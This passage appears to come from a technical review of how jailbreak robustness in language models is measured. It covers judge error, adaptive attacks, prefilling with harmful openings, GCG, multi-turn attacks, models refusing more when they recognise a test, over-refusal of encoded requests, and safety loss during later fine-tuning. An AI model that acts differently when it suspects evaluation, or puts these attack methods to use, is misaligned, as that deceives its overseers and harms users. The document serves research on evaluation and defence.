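The choice of requests can make a measurement invalid. Those 160 requests were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, yet one was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two did not violate it. On a set like this, a checkpoint's ASR can fall because it refuses questions it should answer.

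The judge is the other main source of error. If α is the true probability of success, then for a single attempt

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If it recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on one model, the ASR is 60%. If the figures are 76% and 16% on the other, the ASR is 46%. The two models are equally robust and the judge is equally accurate on both, but they appear 14 points apart. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. For a training run, that would mean checking the judge on each checkpoint under comparison.

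The more attempts red teamers make per request, the more likely a false positive is to be counted as a jailbreak. If a judge mislabels 1% of harmless responses as harmful and its errors are independent, it will report a success on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

### What judges count as a success

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model used as the judge.

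To measure the consequences, Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from the GCG attack on two Llama models. By one author's labels, the attack's success rates were nearly equal, at 4.2% of requests for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, and 3.5% and 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's fake news stories and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

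All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but mostly about attacks that had obviously failed. The 112 disputed responses included 39 of the 48 that the author had labelled as successes. The attack success rate also depended on the cutoff. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

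Large differences persisted when the judge changed. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that removes a pattern associated with refusal from the model's internal activations, and it scored at least 58 points above GCG under every judge. The choice of judge therefore matters most when the candidates have similar scores, as late checkpoints from one run are likely to.

Nguyen and colleagues found far larger disagreements when they compared attacks. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests each and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score. The third method uses a language model with instructions from StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. It scores refusals zero and rates other responses from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are.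 The researchers rescaled and averaged the two ratings and counted a response as a success only if the result was above 0.5, so a response rated 3 on both narrowly misses.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

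Translation into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the StrongREJECT-style judge. The main reason seems to be that many responses only translated the request back into English, and so neither refused nor helped. Nguyen and colleagues found this in 31 of the 50 final responses they read from one model, Vicuna. The study has no independent labels for most responses, so it can't establish which judge is most accurate overall. The classifier's zero for fictional scenarios shows that the judges differ in more than strictness.

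A judge's errors also vary from one test to another. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier was right about 27 of the 33 responses it flagged (82%) but caught only 27 of the 48 labelled successes (56%). *JailMeter* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for HarmBench's judging method on another labelled dataset, where it caught 81% of successes but was right about only 53% of the responses it flagged. The two tests also defined success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) recommends checking judges on more than one dataset, and these figures support that advice.

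### Fixed attack sets

Many evaluations test every model with the same attacks, chosen in advance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The team tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests across eleven kinds of harm. Each model received the requests in plain form and reworked with known jailbreak techniques, always in a single message and without adjustments based on the model's replies. The results cover eleven attacks because the team dropped a twelfth after a problem with the judge.

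The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. But three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations, which the data can't distinguish. The models may have refused because they detected the form of a jailbreak, or they may have failed to interpret the altered request. The judge may also have failed to decode harmful responses.

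*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) documents the same pattern with encoded requests. A Mistral model refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% when they were encoded. The paper proposes sending harmless requests in the same encoding, because a model that refuses those too is reacting to the encoding rather than the harm. The paper also reports that a refusal judge counted a response as a refusal when the model had only repeated the encoded text.

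Results can be negative because the MLCommons figure averages over all attacks, including those that backfire. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, but encoding tricks, direct override instructions and small perturbations of the text did so only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, little more often than plain requests. A real attacker would stop using a technique that made refusal more likely, and could always go back to the plain request. If the benchmark counted a request as broken whenever the plain version or any attacked version succeeded, no model could do better under attack than without it. The three models have therefore been shown to resist many of these attacks on average, which is weaker than resisting an attacker who picks the best one.

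The judge also adds uncertainty. On a sample with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. By the formula above, a judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any model's responses, about twice the 18.65% that the benchmark reports under attack. The judge's error rates on the benchmark's responses must therefore be different, so the published ones can't be used to correct the result. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates of unsafe responses as precise and put more trust in the relative grades.

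### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts for the model or defence under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and broke all of them fully or substantially. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

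Some of the 12 defences targeted jailbreaks, and others targeted prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes for its user, such as an email. Several defences trained the model further, which makes them similar to safety fine-tuning. One of these, Circuit Breakers, trained a model to withstand jailbreaks, but the adaptive attack reached an ASR of 100% against it on HarmBench requests. MetaSecAlign, which trains models to resist prompt injections, had an ASR of 2% on a fixed set of attacks and 96% on an adaptive attack.

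Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that relied on fixed sets of known attacks, or on generic automated attacks not adapted to the defence. They also argue that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, only show that strong attempts to break it failed. Automated attacks alone are not a sufficient test. On a selected group of tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human red-teaming competition together succeeded every time.

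This standard is hard to use for choosing among checkpoints. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. If such an attacker breaks all twenty checkpoints nearly every time, there are no differences for a proxy to predict. Reusing attacks can also distort the comparison. If a red team adapts its attack to one checkpoint and replays the same prompts on another, the second may look more robust only because it hasn't faced an adaptive attack. The team needs to adapt its attack to each checkpoint separately and measure the effort it spends on each.

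### The cost of an attack

Counting attempts is the simplest way to measure effort, but it can mislead. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna. The first repeatedly rewrote each request in five parallel searches, using up to 25 responses from the model, and scored 64%. The second used a fictional scenario, with one response per request, and scored 32%. When both were allowed up to five responses per request, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. The new limit is not the only possible reason the ranking reversed, because the rewriting attack also went from five parallel searches to one. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once and do not claim statistical significance.

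*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in arithmetic operations. It adds up the computation for the target model, the judge and any model that helps write the attack, then plots the share of requests broken against the average computation per request. One summary of this curve is the computation at which half of the requests are broken. The table lists the ASR within ten steps, then this summary in trillions of operations, for four stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

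| Training stage | Gradient-based attack | Rewriting by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% (59) | 100% (11) | 100% (9) |
| After SFT | 31% (not reached) | 42% (not reached) | 50% (52) |
| After DPO | 52% (521) | 75% (80) | 67% (41) |
| After RLVR | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |

The model was most robust after SFT, and both later stages made it easier to break. A team that released the final checkpoint by default would have lost much of that robustness without noticing. After DPO, breaking half of the requests took about 13 times as much computation with the gradient-based attack as with templates, so a defender has more reason to worry about templates. The judge was a small language model and each attack stopped after ten steps, so it is unclear how the stages would compare under longer attacks.

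### Models that recognise a test

Red teaming estimates how a model will behave in use, and the estimate will be too favourable if the model refuses more often when it detects a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, which is consistent with models refusing more when they detect a test. But adding instead that the situation was real lowered it even more, to 12.2%. Perhaps any remark about the stakes makes models more careful, whether or not it mentions a test. When responses were scored by keyword matching, only one of 140 comparisons showed a significant change, compared with 21 when a language model judged them.

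Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes remark that a request looks like a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused 79.8% of the time when their reasoning mentioned suspecting a safety test, and less often when it didn't. This doesn't show that suspicion causes refusal, because a blatantly harmful request could easily prompt both.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on the causal effect of such remarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that they raise Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on one benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect in open-weight reasoning models, even when they inserted the remarks into the models' reasoning.

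Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, suggest why the results might conflict. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, they located the internal units whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and other sentences. Holding those units at their ordinary level nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested. It also reduced refusals, even in responses that would have contained no such remark. Losing the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from the units' direct effect on refusal. In this model, then, recognising a test and refusing a request partly depend on the same units.

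Feng and colleagues also found that another open model, OLMo 3, remarked on tests about equally often after the SFT and DPO stages, and substantially more often after RLVR. Checkpoints from a single run can thus differ in how readily they recognise a test. If recognition raises refusals, a later checkpoint could look safer in tests without being safer in ordinary use. A proxy such as the refusal rate during training might not reveal the problem, because it is also measured with a test. The proxy and the red-team result could rise together while behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same.

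### Naming the attacker

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training made the model more robust to attacks that only require sending it messages. The ASR fell from 98% to 75% for the rewriting attack and from 86% to 83% for templates. But the ASR of the gradient-based attack, which requires the model's weights, rose from 36% to 67%.

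The SafeRL version is more robust than the other model to the rewriting attack but less robust to the gradient-based one, so no single ranking of the two models can be correct for both attacks. A signal can therefore be a valid proxy for robustness to one attacker and not another. The claim that a signal "predicts jailbreak robustness" is incomplete without specifying what access the attacker has, how many attempts or how much computation they can use, whether they adapt to the model, which requests they make, and who judges the responses. A company that keeps its weights private might reasonably choose checkpoints using a signal validated only against rewriting and templates. If it later published the weights, it would need new evidence that the signal is valid.

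## Divergence from the unaligned model, token by token

A single KL divergence for whole responses measures how far safety fine-tuning has moved a model, but doesn't show where in the response the change occurs. Qi and colleagues therefore computed the divergence at each token. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but later researchers have adopted the measurement, and some treat a large divergence deep into a harmful answer as a sign of robustness.

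### How the measurement works

The measurement needs a harmful request and a complete harmful answer to it. A program gives the base model and the aligned model the same input, which is the request followed by the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. The divergence at position k is

D(k) = KL( aligned model's probabilities for token k ‖ base model's probabilities for token k )

The program repeats this at every position and averages D(k) over many pairs of requests and answers to produce a curve. Neither model writes any text of its own. An aligned model would hardly ever begin such an answer, so the curve describes how it would continue if something had already made it start one.

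In the earlier example, the base model refuses the request with probability 0.20 and the aligned model with probability 0.98, a divergence of 1.48 nats before any of the answer appears. If, ten tokens into the harmful answer, the base model turns back to a refusal with probability 0.01 and the aligned model with probability 0.03, the divergence there is about 0.01 nats. Fine-tuning has then changed how the model starts its response but has barely changed how it continues a harmful one.

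Qi and colleagues used the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, with answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their aligned versions. In both pairs, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment, meaning that fine-tuning has changed the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally with two conditions. Early in the response, the aligned model closely matches the refusals in its training data, and beyond some later position its probabilities are nearly the same as the base model's.

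If safety depends mainly on the opening words of a response, a base model should look safe when its response already begins with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by writing the first words of the response and letting each base model finish. The table gives the share of harmful responses.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
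| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Neither model had any safety fine-tuning. They had learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows an apology, and that was enough.

The reverse experiment gave the aligned models the opening tokens of the harmful answers. As the number of supplied tokens grew, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first five tokens raised it to 42.1%, and another 35 raised it only to 57.0%. Researchers call this a prefilling attack, and anyone who can write the start of the model's response can attempt it.

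These two experiments are better evidence than the curve, because they show what the model does after the opening is changed. Newer models have the same weakness. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them with long harmful openings. The attack succeeded 90.1% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.9% against Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1% against Qwen-3-8B.

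Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning produces shallow alignment because nothing in it rewards deeper alignment. People who write training examples do not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

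Lyu and colleagues add an explanation based on gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict most of the rest, so it has little to learn from the later tokens. They prove that at the start of training, under both SFT and DPO, the gradient from a later token approaches zero as the base model's probability for that token approaches 1. In their measurements on two Llama models, however, the average probability settled at around 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.99 for an opening token with probability 0.01 and 0.5 for a later token with probability 0.5. This imbalance is far milder than in the proof, so it probably explains only part of the pattern.

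### Training that deepens the divergence

Qi and colleagues give an extreme example of the danger. Fine-tuning could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leave the probabilities of all later tokens unchanged. The model would never produce the answer on its own, but an attacker who supplied the first token would get the rest.

Their remedy was to train on what they call safety recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They made these from 256 requests, setting k to zero half the time and drawing it evenly from 1 to 100 otherwise. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on a mixture of these examples and ordinary instructions. The divergence at later tokens of harmful answers rose to a much higher level, and the ASR fell for every attack in the main comparison:

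| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model lost little of its usefulness. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, went from 51.8 to 49.5.

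The first two rows are the least surprising, since the model was trained to recover from harmful openings. The GCG and varied sampling rows are more informative because the training did not include those attacks. But both attacks also depend on the opening. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string that, when added to the request, makes a compliant opening likely. Varied sampling draws many responses, and some have a compliant opening by chance. All three attacks therefore resemble the situation in which Qi and colleagues measured divergence.

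The experiment is also limited evidence for a proxy, because it compares only one model before and after one change to its training. Divergence and robustness rose together, but the same training caused both increases, and two points aren't enough to show whether a checkpoint with a moderately higher divergence curve would be moderately more robust.

### Evidence that greater divergence goes with robustness

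A comparison of several training methods gives the measure better support. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained models both to refuse even after a harmful opening and to assign lower probability to harmful answers. A weighted version gives more weight to tokens such as "cannot" that turn a response towards refusal. Models trained on harmful openings diverged further from the original model than the DPO model did, and more evenly across positions. The model trained with the weighted version diverged most and was the most robust to supplied openings. Zhao and colleagues call the correlation between divergence and robustness strong.

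The paper gives no coefficient for this pattern, which rests on only a handful of training methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Divergence was also measured on the training data, where a method that fits the data closely will tend to diverge most. The attack results for Llama-3-8B show how far the pattern extends. They cover AutoDAN, which searches for readable text to add to a request, and a multi-turn attack, which leads up to the harmful request over a conversation.

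| Training method | Harmful opening | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| Dual-objective | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| Weighted dual-objective | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

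Zhao and colleagues conclude that the ASR for supplied openings reliably measures overall robustness. This is roughly true of the first five rows, but not of representation rerouting (the method behind the Circuit Breakers defence), which did best against the other three attacks and was still weak against supplied openings. On Gemma-2-2B, DPO was the weakest of the four new training runs against supplied openings, with an ASR of 6.0%, but it beat both SFT and the unweighted dual-objective method in multi-turn conversations. If robustness to supplied openings doesn't reliably indicate robustness to other attacks, a measure that tracks it won't either.

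*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded reasoning models for identifying harmful intent in their reasoning and for keeping both the reasoning and the answer safe. Divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. The method blocked 96% of GCG attacks and 98% of attacks from each of two methods that use another model to rewrite the request. Three rival methods blocked between 84% and 98%.

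Sun and colleagues present the curve as evidence of deep alignment, but they did not test whether divergence predicts robustness across models, and none of their attacks supplied the opening of the response. A simpler possible explanation is that the curve reflects a new reasoning format. Before the reinforcement learning, they taught the model to follow a fixed series of steps, from assessing the request to refusing and redirecting the user. This would raise the divergence at many positions whether or not it made the model safer. The late part of the curve is also hard to compare with the early part, because the average at each position covers only the responses long enough to reach it.

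### Divergence has no direction

KL divergence measures the size of a change and not its direction. Suppose a base model refuses a request half the time. An aligned model that refuses 98% of the time has a divergence of

0.98 ln(0.98/0.50) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.50) ≈ 0.595 nats

A model that refuses only 2% of the time has the same divergence, because the two terms swap places. Qi and colleagues likewise call KL divergence "a neutral measure of distributional differences" and rely on attacks to show that their augmented model is safer.

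The tie is exact only because the base model refuses half the time. Deep in a harmful answer, a base model rarely turns back to a refusal. If it turns back with probability 0.01, a model that never does would diverge from it by only 0.01 nats, so on this simple scale a large value could only mean more refusal. But a real measurement also picks up changes in style, so a large value need not mean more refusal.

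*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses a signed measure of how much fine-tuning suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Suppression is the token's log-probability under the unaligned model minus its log-probability under the aligned one, so it is negative if fine-tuning makes the token more likely. If fine-tuning lowers a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.05, the suppression is ln 10, or about 2.3. The paper's training method applies DPO to easy examples before hard ones. With this method, mean suppression over positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The ASR across five jailbreak attacks fell by 16.5 percentage points compared with standard DPO, averaged over three model families and three training runs for each.

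This comparison is closer to what a development team needs because it changes the training recipe and tests several attacks, including one that supplies a harmful opening. But the signed measure only records how much less likely one particular wording has become, so a model could score well by using a synonym and then giving the same harmful help.

### An average can hide the prompt an attacker needs

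The curve is an average over requests, but an attacker can choose the request. Suppose fine-tuning the model that diverges by 1.484 nats on a harmful request has that effect on 999 of every 1,000 prompts and no effect on the last. The mean falls by only 0.1%. On the unaffected prompt, the model behaves exactly like the base model, so an attacker only has to find that prompt.

No team could detect a difference that small. A random set of 330 prompts would include at least one such prompt only about 28% of the time, and ordinary variation between prompts would hide its effect on the mean. Looking at the lowest values instead of the average helps only if the set contains the weak prompts. A plain refusal rate has the same problem, but a red team searches for exceptions, whereas the divergence is computed on a fixed set of texts.

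Bach and colleagues raise a related objection to averaging within a position. One KL value combines the changes to every token in the vocabulary, so it doesn't show which tokens fine-tuning failed to change. They instead look for individual tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model.

### The result depends on whose text the models read

Both models read a text that someone has chosen, and a different text can give a different curve. This also explains why the per-token curve differs from the divergence in the RLHF penalty. For whole responses,

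KL(aligned ‖ base) = Σₖ average of D(k)

where the average runs over openings that the aligned model writes itself. If the model begins a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses, a divergence of 5 nats at some position after such openings adds only 0.005 nats to the total. The KL value that a team logs during RLHF therefore contains almost no information about depth on harmful answers. A team that wants the curve must compute it separately on answers the model would not write.

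Researchers have measured this divergence on different text. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers from another model, and Zhao and colleagues used their training data. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's replies to the attacks. Its original models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, had already had safety training, so "divergence from the base model" means something different there. Because of these differences, the heights of the curves can't be compared across studies.

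Ma and colleagues' results also show that sustained divergence doesn't always make a model much safer. They trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent and a decision to comply or refuse before replying. For comparison, they gave the original models the same instructions without the training. The table shows the average share of safe responses on five sets of multi-turn attacks. Each range covers two versions of the method, which use slightly different instructions and rewards.

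| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 46.1% |
| New instructions only | 60.5% to 66.3% | 71.1% to 71.8% |
| New instructions and training | 90.4% to 92.9% | 87.6% to 93.4% |

Both the instructed models and the trained models diverged sharply from the original at the first token and stayed apart from it throughout, because a model that starts by assessing the user's intent writes a different kind of text from one that starts answering at once. For one of the two versions on Llama, that divergence came with a safety gain of less than one percentage point. When Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of training by comparing the trained models with the instructed ones, the divergence peaked near the decision and then faded. Most of the gain on Llama thus came from a change concentrated in one part of the response. The trained Llama models also refused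 more harmless requests, about 20% in one test compared with 10% for the original.

The choice of text also matters because harmful content can begin partway through a response. Lyu and colleagues placed short harmful passages inside refusals and found that models could continue with harmful content, even after a long stretch of refusing. A curve measured on answers that are harmful from the first token does not cover these mixed texts. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a model needs to be able to return to a refusal from any point in its response, and that depth is not the fundamental property.

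### Contrastive decoding

Bach and colleagues produced the largest divergences in this literature without any further training. Contrastive decoding changes how a program picks each token, using the scores that the models assign before converting them to probabilities. For tokens the base model favours more than the aligned model does, they set

new score = aligned score − α × (base score − aligned score)

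where α controls the strength of the penalty. In ordinary use, the divergence between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its base model fell from about 1.8 nats at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. With contrastive decoding it fell from about 10 nats to about 6. The success rate of harmful openings four tokens long dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general benchmarks moved by a point or two, though the score on ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

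The large drop in attack success shows that exaggerating the differences made by safety fine-tuning was enough to protect this model against short harmful openings. This suggests that the aligned model already differed from the base model in a useful direction at these positions, but too weakly to change its behaviour.

It does not show that a divergence of 6 to 10 nats indicates robustness, because the penalty pushes the model away from whatever the base model favours and so raises the divergence by construction. Suppose the only choice at some position is between a comma and a full stop, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, while the aligned model gives each 0.50. The divergence is 0.02 nats. With log-probabilities as the scores and α set to 10, contrastive decoding cuts the comma to 0.14 and raises the divergence to 0.46 nats, without making any harmful request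 harder to answer. The tokens that Bach and colleagues' method penalised were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. They take this as a sign that safety training changes a model's style as a whole. That is possible, but the mix of tokens also means that much of the added divergence may have nothing to do with safety.

A model can also easily reach a large KL divergence by changing in a useless or harmful direction. A model that always chose a token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.0003 would diverge by about 8.1 nats, whatever that token was. Bach and colleagues' result depends on the direction in which they pushed the model, and the KL value doesn't show that direction. They tested one model against one kind of attack, so their result can't establish how divergence and robustness vary together across models.

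### Depth as an explanation of some attacks

Qi and colleagues proposed depth as an explanation of why several known attacks work. They said that it does not explain every vulnerability and warned that future adaptive attacks might defeat their own remedy, so they could fairly reply that most of these objections address a claim they did not make. Their explanation has good support. Starting a base model's response with a refusal makes the model look safe, starting an aligned model's response with harmful text makes it unsafe, and training a model to recover from harmful openings removes most of their effect. None of these findings depends on the sign of a KL divergence or on an average KL divergence.

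The explanation also implies that the measure should fail for some attacks. Depth on harmful answers should matter when an attack works by getting the model past its opening refusal, but much less when the attack keeps the model from recognising that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues' figures fit this. On Llama-3-8B, their weighted method cut the ASR for supplied openings from 54.7% to 3.4%, but the multi-turn ASR only from 52.1% to 44.7%.

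Ma and colleagues found the opposite combination. Their trained models strongly resisted multi-turn attacks, but when the researchers forced a decision to refuse and then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply, the protection weakened as the supplied text grew longer. On Qwen3-8B, training added only a little protection against this kind of attack. Ma and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model because their attacker can only send messages. This weakness would be serious for a company that publishes its weights or lets customers write the start of a response.

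If the red team will use supplied openings, a curve that falls close to zero after a few tokens gives the team with twenty checkpoints a reason to expect trouble. But supplying an opening is also a quick test, and it shows whether a checkpoint is more or less robust, while the divergence shows only how much it differs from the unaligned model. The curve is more useful after that test, for locating where in the response the protection ends. Late checkpoints may also differ too little in robustness for the curve to help compare them. When Zhao and colleagues tracked Gemma-2-2B over ten passes through the training data, most of the gain in robustness to supplied openings came in the first pass.

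## Divergence from the aligned model in later fine-tuning

Models often receive more training after safety fine-tuning. The developer may train the model for mathematics, and customers may adapt it to legal questions or customer support. Even harmless data of this kind can weaken a model's refusals. A team can look for this damage by measuring KL divergence from the aligned model. A large divergence is then a warning of lost safety, whereas researchers treat a large divergence from the base model as a sign of gained safety.

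### Why the direction reverses

Suppose the aligned model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.98. If later fine-tuning makes it refuse every time, then

KL(later to aligned) = ln(1/0.98) ≈ 0.02 nats

If it now refuses only half the time, then

KL(later to aligned) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.98) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.02) ≈ 1.27 nats

The aligned model already almost always refuses, so on this simple scale the later model can move far from it only by refusing less.

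| Reference model | Prompts | Expected meaning of a larger divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Harmful requests, usually followed by part of a harmful answer | More safety gained |
| Aligned model | Harmful requests | More safety lost |

Changes in style also raise the divergence, so a large value is a reason to test the model and not proof that it has become unsafe.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that models that moved further from their starting point during safety training kept more of their safety during later fine-tuning, provided they had not moved so far that they became less helpful. During that later fine-tuning, however, safety fell as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions.

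The choice of prompts matters as much as the reference. A model that learns mathematics should change its answers to mathematics questions, and divergence on those questions mostly reflects the learning. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, make this precise. They define alignment loss as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal responses, such as refusals of harmful requests. If the aligned model's responses already match the ideal ones exactly, then

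alignment loss = average of KL(aligned to later) over the alignment prompts

The alignment prompts may be very different from the fine-tuning data, so a team that logs divergence only on its fine-tuning prompts could see a small value even as the model stops refusing harmful requests.

### How quickly safety can disappear

Qi and colleagues measured the per-token divergence while they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples. It grew first in the opening tokens, where they had found most of the effect of safety training. Within six parameter updates, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. A team that saved a checkpoint every hundred updates would have had none from during this rise.

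Fine-tuning on harmless data usually erodes safety more slowly than fine-tuning on harmful data, and the loss need not be proportional to the distance the model moves. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset. Distance here means how far the parameters moved in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour, not KL divergence. Early in the run, this distance rose quickly from 0 to 6.0, while the safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The score then dropped below 1.0. Extrapolating from the early part of the run would have predicted a much safer model.

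*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored harmless training examples before fine-tuning by how strongly each would push the model towards complying with requests. Training on high-scoring examples weakened safety significantly, while training on low-scoring ones largely preserved it.

### The fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why damage can start slowly and then accelerate. Their main result is that, under certain conditions, alignment loss early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

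The argument defines alignment loss as a KL divergence, which assumes that the aligned model is already ideal. They call this assumption idealised and say that weaker local conditions would do. For small changes to the parameters, the loss is roughly quadratic, so doubling a change in a given direction makes the loss about four times as large. The theory also requires that a few directions in parameter space account for nearly all of the effect on alignment, that the new task's first updates run almost at right angles to these sensitive directions, and that the curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path of training towards them.

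Under these conditions, after training time t,

movement in the sensitive directions ≥ (γ/2)t² − εt − an error of order t³

where γ is the strength of the bending, ε is the small initial overlap, and the movement is weighted by its effect on alignment. The alignment loss is about half the square of this movement. If the smaller terms are negligible, it is at least γ²t⁴/8.

If a model followed this law exactly, doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16. A divergence of 0.001 nats after 10 steps would become 0.016 nats after 20 and 0.256 nats after 40. A near-zero reading early in a run would then be poor evidence of the divergence at the end. Springer and colleagues also conclude that steering the first updates away from the sensitive directions isn't enough, because the training path can curve back toward them.

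The law gives only a minimum and covers only a short initial period of idealised, continuous training. When the new task overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the loss grows with the square of time, which is faster at first. The two theorems also don't fully establish the law. The quadratic formula has an error of the order of the cube of the total parameter change, and that change grows in proportion to t. The error could therefore be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so deriving the law requires a smaller error than the theorem guarantees.

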